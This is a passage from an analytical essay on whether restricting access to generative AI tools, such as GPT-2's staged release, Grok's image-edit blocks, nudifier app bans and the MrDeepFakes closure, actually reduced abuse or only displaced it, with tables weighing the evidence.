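Logs don't show whether the person in a photo agreed. A husband who asks for a picture of his wife in a bikini types the same words whether or not she knows about it. Tamkin and colleagues list a similar limit for Clio, which can work out what a conversation was about but can't establish the user's intention. Logs also end when the user saves the result, so they don't show whether he kept a fake nude to himself or sent it to the woman's employer. A developer can therefore learn little from them about *h*, the harm done by each abuser.

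A developer can't estimate the marginal fraction *m* from a preview because a preview doesn't show what abusers would have done without the tool. The developer could ask rejected applicants what they did next, but the abusers among them are unlikely to answer truthfully.

A developer also can't use a preview to count the people who will become abusers because the tool exists, as some Grok users probably did. Their interest would not have shown up in forum posts or search data beforehand.

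If the developer plans to publish the weights, even a large preview with randomly selected testers measures the wrong population. The preview runs on the developer's servers, where testers know the company can see what they do. Some of the people who most want to run the model themselves want to avoid that monitoring, so they have little reason to join the preview.

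## Whether restricting access changed the outcomes

An estimate of the user mix can tell a developer that a tool needs restricting, but not whether a restriction will work. It works if less abuse happens overall, not just less in one place. Judging that takes three figures: the amount of abuse before the restriction, the amount afterwards in the same place, and the amount that turned up elsewhere. Nobody seems to have all three for any of these cases:

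| Case | Restriction | Timing | Measured effect | Displacement | Evidence on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Withholding the larger versions | Before release | OpenAI found little misuse | Another group published a similar model | Weak: no comparison |
| Voice Engine, from 2024 | Withholding, then vetting | Before release | None published | Rivals already sold cloning | None |
| DeepNude, 2019 | Withdrawal | Four days after | None | Copies within days, a free bot within weeks | Weak: nobody counted users who gave up |
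| VibeVoice, 2025 | Withdrawal of the code | Within ten days | None | Copies within days | Weak: same reason |
| MrDeepFakes, 2025 | Closure of the site | After about seven years | Deepfake posts rose on other forums | Possible, but not the whole rise | Fair: comparison groups, but two events at once |
| ElevenLabs, 2023 | Payment | Days after | None published | Free rivals by 2025 | Weak |
| Grok on X, 2026 | Payment | Under two weeks after | Fewer images, no figure | Other routes to Grok stayed free | Weak |
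| Grok on X, 2026 | Block on revealing edits of real people | About two weeks after | Images of people in minimal attire fell from about 50% to under 10% | Grok's app and website | Fair: one before-and-after measurement |
| Civitai, 2025 | Ban on models of real people | Over two years after | At least 50,000 models deleted | At least 5,000 on another site | Fair for files, weak for pictures |
| Nudifiers in app stores, 2026 | Ban on the apps | After | Most of 102 reported apps deleted | Disguised apps | Fair for apps, weak for pictures |
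| Stalkerware, 2020–21 | Store rules, ban on one seller | Years after | Detections halved in two years | Sellers' own websites | Weak: the number of phones scanned is unknown |
| EU nudifier ban, December 2026 | Legal ban | After | Nine of ten large sites open on the first day | Too early | Too early |

### Withholding, vetting, payment and blocking

The measures described as restricting access stop different people. Withholding a tool, or withdrawing it later, stops everyone who doesn't already have a copy. Vetting stops applicants the company doesn't trust. Requiring payment stops people who won't pay or don't want their name on file. Blocking one use stops requests for that use no matter who makes them, and leaves the rest of the tool available.

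Blocking has the best evidence of reducing abuse, and that evidence comes from Grok, whose public images had become much less revealing by mid-January 2026. But some of the abuse may have moved to places the researchers weren't sampling. CNN (2026) reported that the paywall applied only to people who asked Grok's account for a picture. Any user could still use an "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X, and Grok's website and app were still free. AI Forensics sampled pictures made by Grok's account, so it would have missed abusers who switched to the website. X's measures probably reduced public humiliation more than they reduced the number of fakes.

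Requiring payment reduced the number of images on X, but nobody has shown that it reduced the share that were abusive. ElevenLabs has published no counts from before and after its paywall.

There is no data for comparing outcomes with and without vetting. OpenAI and Microsoft don't appear to have published how many applicants for voice cloning they turned away, or what abuse they found among the customers they accepted. If a vetted service has had no scandal, vetting may have kept abusers out, or abusers may never have applied because rival services were easier to use.

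The makers of DeepNude and VibeVoice withdrew their downloadable tools, but the software was on other hosts within days. It is unknown how many users followed it there, so these cases are better evidence about whether the software stayed available than about whether abuse fell.

A block also works less well when the company enforcing it doesn't run the model. Apple and Google can remove a nudifier from their stores, but the operator's servers keep running. The stores seemed clear of nudifiers in June 2026. Four months later, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) described a test in which four accounts set up for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 such apps, with or without parental controls. Apps the stores had since removed still worked on the test phones.

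(The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue between them. Like the January download figures, these totals must include many ordinary users.)

Some operators also hide their apps' purpose from the app store. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reported that researchers had uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps looked like harmless tools and revealed a deepfake interface only after installation.

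### The closure of MrDeepFakes

The best-designed study of displacement, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), concerns a website rather than a tool. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, shut down around May 5, 2025, after a service provider permanently cut it off. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. The study examines how these two events together affected activity on three other forums, two pornographic sites labeled A and B and 4chan's board for adult requests.

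The researchers used *synthetic control* because a before-and-after count would have mixed any effect with the forums' general growth. On each forum, they found the weighted mix of sections for other kinds of pornography whose weekly posts best matched the deepfake section's until late April 2025. They used this mix to forecast what the deepfake section would have done without the closure and the law. They then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had concerned it, to see how often a similar gap between actual and forecast posts appears by chance.

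| Section | Weekly posts above or below forecast | Rank among the sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86 percent asked for synthetic sexual images. The evidence from 4chan is the weakest of the three, because ten sections are too few to meet the usual standard of statistical significance and the site was offline for eleven days in April.

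Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure redistributed the activity instead of suppressing it. The evidence for the rise is convincing, but I would not call the whole rise redistribution because the numbers don't match.

MrDeepFakes had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or 130 a week. Site A alone gained 737 a week. If every contributor had moved there and kept posting at the old average rate, that would explain less than a fifth of the gain. MrDeepFakes was probably busier at the end than on average, but interest in AI-made pornography was also growing for other reasons, such as better tools. Synthetic control can't remove that growth, because better tools would increase posting in the deepfake sections but not in the comparison sections. The rise on Site A began in March, before either event.

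The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the closure reduced deepfake activity overall, but it can't show whether activity would have grown even faster if MrDeepFakes had stayed open.

Of the two unnamed sites, Site A seems to ignore requests to remove material, and its infrastructure has links to Belize. Site B generally complies with such requests and gained far fewer posts. Two sites are too few to prove anything, but one would expect this difference if people prefer sites where the rules aren't enforced.

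Earlier research on closures found mixed results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some studies in which bans reduced activity on the original platform and others in which communities moved elsewhere. In 2018 two large sex-advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking, and advertisements on offshore sites increased within months.

### GPT-2's staged release

The practice of releasing an AI model in stages goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It had built the model in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and published the smallest first. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social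 Impacts of Language Models*, describe the steps:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Between stages of the release, OpenAI looked for misuse. It sorted possible abusers into three types: people with little skill, programmers able to build a tool for something like web spam, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. It also monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. Four universities and institutes studied the model under legal agreements. Cornell researchers, for example, tested how easily people fell for its texts and found diminishing returns from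 the larger versions.

The people monitoring the forums found little beyond discussion of misuse. Most of those discussing it showed a limited understanding of the technology. OpenAI attributed the discussions to the press coverage, and they had declined by mid-May. Only a few people announced explicit plans, and nobody seemed to be writing code for spam or phishing. OpenAI cited this "minimal evidence of misuse" as one reason for publishing the full model.

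There are at least three possible explanations for the little misuse OpenAI found. Staged release may have held abusers back, GPT-2 may not have been much use to them, or OpenAI may have missed what they did. Solaiman and colleagues concede that the most capable groups are hard to observe. Monitoring public forums would also have missed the Harvard student who used GPT-2 in 2019 to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Anderljung and Hazell recount that officials took the comments seriously until the student told them GPT-2 had written them. The three explanations are impossible to separate without a similar model that was released all at once.

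*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim of GPT-2's staged release as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. That is a more modest goal than preventing misuse, and OpenAI did get some of that time. The paper also proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because outside auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI chose the testers itself for GPT-2 and, five years later, for Voice Engine.

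### Would others have released it anyway?

The creator of DeepNude said that if he didn't make the program, somebody else would within a year. Many developers could make the same argument. If the capability will reach the public anyway, a developer who withholds it gives up the benefits and prevents no harm.

The argument relies on marginal risk, but Kapoor and colleagues don't take the idea that far. They ask anyone who warns about an open model to work through six steps: name the threat, describe the existing risk and the existing defences, show what the model adds, consider how easily new defences could counter it, and state the uncertainties. Six of the seven published analyses they checked were incomplete. The same demand for evidence applies to people who say a release adds no risk.

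Kapoor and colleagues judge that stopping the spread of image models used to make intimate images is generally not feasible, since many run on an ordinary laptop or phone. But they consider a crackdown on models tailored to make such images both feasible and warranted. The argument that restriction is futile is therefore strong for Stable Diffusion and weaker for an add-on that reproduces one woman's likeness. Civitai's ban a year later partly supports their view, since a single host could delete tens of thousands of files but not the copies held elsewhere.

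GPT-2 is a better test than DeepNude of whether others will release a capability that its developer restricts, because most copies of DeepNude were the original program. A group at Brown University and Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, each rebuilt GPT-2 from OpenAI's description. The Brown group published a similar model in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. Leahy announced that he would publish his version, but researchers persuaded him not to. Once the Brown model was out, withholding OpenAI's largest version for another three months can't have achieved much.

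Displacement also has to be nearly complete and immediate for a restriction to be futile. Suppose 1,000 abusers would each make one harmful picture a month for a year, 12,000 in all, but the developer closes the tool. If 200 of them switch to another tool at once, 500 need three months to find one, and 300 give up, the closure prevents 1,500 pictures through delay and 3,600 through people giving up. That is 43 percent of the total, although 70 percent of the abusers end up with another tool. With *h* at 50, a release would then still need a benign share of more than 95 percent.

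These numbers are invented, and real abusers may switch faster now that they can easily find a nudifier with a search engine. But the rush to Grok suggests that easy access matters even when many similar tools exist.

Laws seem to influence companies more than users. Civitai cited new legislation, among other pressures, when it banned models of real people. The provider that cut off MrDeepFakes did so within a week of the House vote, though nobody has confirmed that the vote was the reason. Meanwhile, users posted more than before, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three forums were removing material. The EU's ban may have more effect because it covers the tools themselves, but on its first day most of the large nudifiers kept operating as before.

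### Structured access

The main alternative to publishing a model is to let people use it without giving them the file. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that a model is both information people can copy and a tool people can use, and that a developer can share the tool while keeping the information. To do this, the developer needs controls on use, such as filters and rules about who may do what, and controls that stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape them. A service on the developer's own servers suits both kinds of control.

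Shevlane thinks that publishing part of the information seldom works, because a recipient knows either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft published its chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but people could find substitutes online. It did something similar with VibeVoice, perhaps unintentionally, when it removed the code while one version of the weights remained available. Shevlane also counts GPT-2 as a partial release. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, so holding back the larger ones was a poorly targeted way to prevent misuse.

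The contrast between Grok and DeepNude supports Shevlane's view that hosting gives the operator control over use, but that control helps only if the operator is willing to use it. Commercial nudifiers are also hosted services, and their operators could block abuse immediately. xAI could have done so from the first day but acted only after an outcry. Shevlane proposes that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access, which is roughly what the EU now does for fake nudes.

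### What honest users lose

The staged release of GPT-2 did little harm to benign users. By November 2019 people were already using the smaller versions to complete code, correct grammar and write poetry, so it mostly delayed better results by a few months. It was harder on researchers who wanted the large model early, because each partnership required lengthy legal negotiations.

Keeping a model on the developer's servers has drawbacks for legitimate users and researchers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers sometimes need a model without filters, and they can't repeat an experiment if the company has retired the version they used. The host also holds most of the evidence about abuse. After X refused to share its data on Grok, Fontana and colleagues probably had to break the platform's rules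 to collect any.

Critics of structured access also object that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it, which is the power that matters. This is right for synthetic NCII, since a woman whose classmates make fake nudes of her gains nothing from downloading the same model. But a hosted service doesn't give her a say either unless somebody outside the company sets the rules. On Civitai, payment firms had more influence than anyone depicted in the models or anyone who used the site lawfully.

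Of the restrictions in these cases, blocking a single use generally burdens honest users least. A paywall excludes everyone who can't pay, and vetting tends to favour established companies over individuals. Withholding a tool denies honest users all of its benefits, which is hard to justify for voice cloning but easy for a program that only undresses people in images.

A restriction can also increase legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as many spam emails if companies did not invest in filtering, which would make email much less useful to everyone. Fake nudes may have a similar effect on photographs. If women and girls stop posting pictures of themselves because anyone can turn them into fake nudes, a working block would lead some of them to post again. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect would be.
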